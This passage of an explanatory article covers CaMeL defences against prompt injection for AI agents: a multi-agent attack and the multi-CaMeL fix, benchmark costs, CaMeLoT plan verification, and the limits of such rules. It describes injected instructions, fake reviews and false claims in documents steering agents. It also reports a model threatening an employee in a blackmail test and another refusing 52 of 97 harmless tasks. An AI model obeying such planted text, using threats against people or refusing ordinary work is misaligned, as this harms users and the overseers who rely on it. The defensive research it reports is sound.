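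Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, yet the system as a whole was insecure. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted source of data is vulnerable to this kind of attack for some requests. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter stops an agent from sending another agent any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

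The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to plan how to handle data it can't see. The agents did reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output format.

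GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test a company using CaMeL would have accepted those drawbacks for no measurable gain. This is a good result for training, and it shows that a newer model can be much safer than an older one. But even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 0.4%, and attackers who adapt their methods may do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming exercise in which such attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

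Training a model to be cautious can also make it less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check each action just before it happens, so a bad plan may be half finished by the time a policy blocks it. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check closer to a compiler's in their system, CaMeLoT. It converts the plan into a map of every order in which the steps could run, then uses an established verification tool to look for any order that breaks a rule.

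For example, a company might require approval from its incident-response team before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. Before the agent uses any tools, CaMeLoT rejects a plan that could skip this approval. It also gives the privileged model an example of how the plan would break the rule, so the model can correct the plan. The check assumes that a loop in the plan may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, much as Rust's compiler rejects some correct programs.

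Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a file, can't be checked until the plan runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for strong guarantees, partly because the type of a value can change while a program runs. CaMeL's restricted version of Python leaves out some troublesome features, such as open-ended loops, but plans would be easier to check in a language designed for them.

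### What rules around a model cannot cover

CaMeL controls what an agent does with tools but doesn't control what it tells people. If a chatbot wrongly advises someone with chest pain to wait a week before seeing a doctor, it hasn't used a tool, so there is no action for a policy to block. An attacker can also plant false claims in a document that a user asks the agent to summarise. The agent would follow its plan exactly, but the user would still get a misleading summary.

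Outside text can also influence which parts of a plan run. If the plan is to book a hotel when its reviews are good and look elsewhere when they are bad, someone who writes fake reviews can affect the choice. Because the privileged model sets the plan before any model reads the outside text, CaMeL is poorly suited to open-ended requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks".

CaMeL also trusts the user and relies on the privileged model to write a reasonable plan. If the user is malicious or the model writes a harmful plan, only the policies can prevent the harm, and they can block only what someone has been able to define. In Anthropic's blackmail test, a policy could have stopped the model from emailing outsiders, but the model threatened a company employee, and no exact rule separates a threat from an ordinary message.
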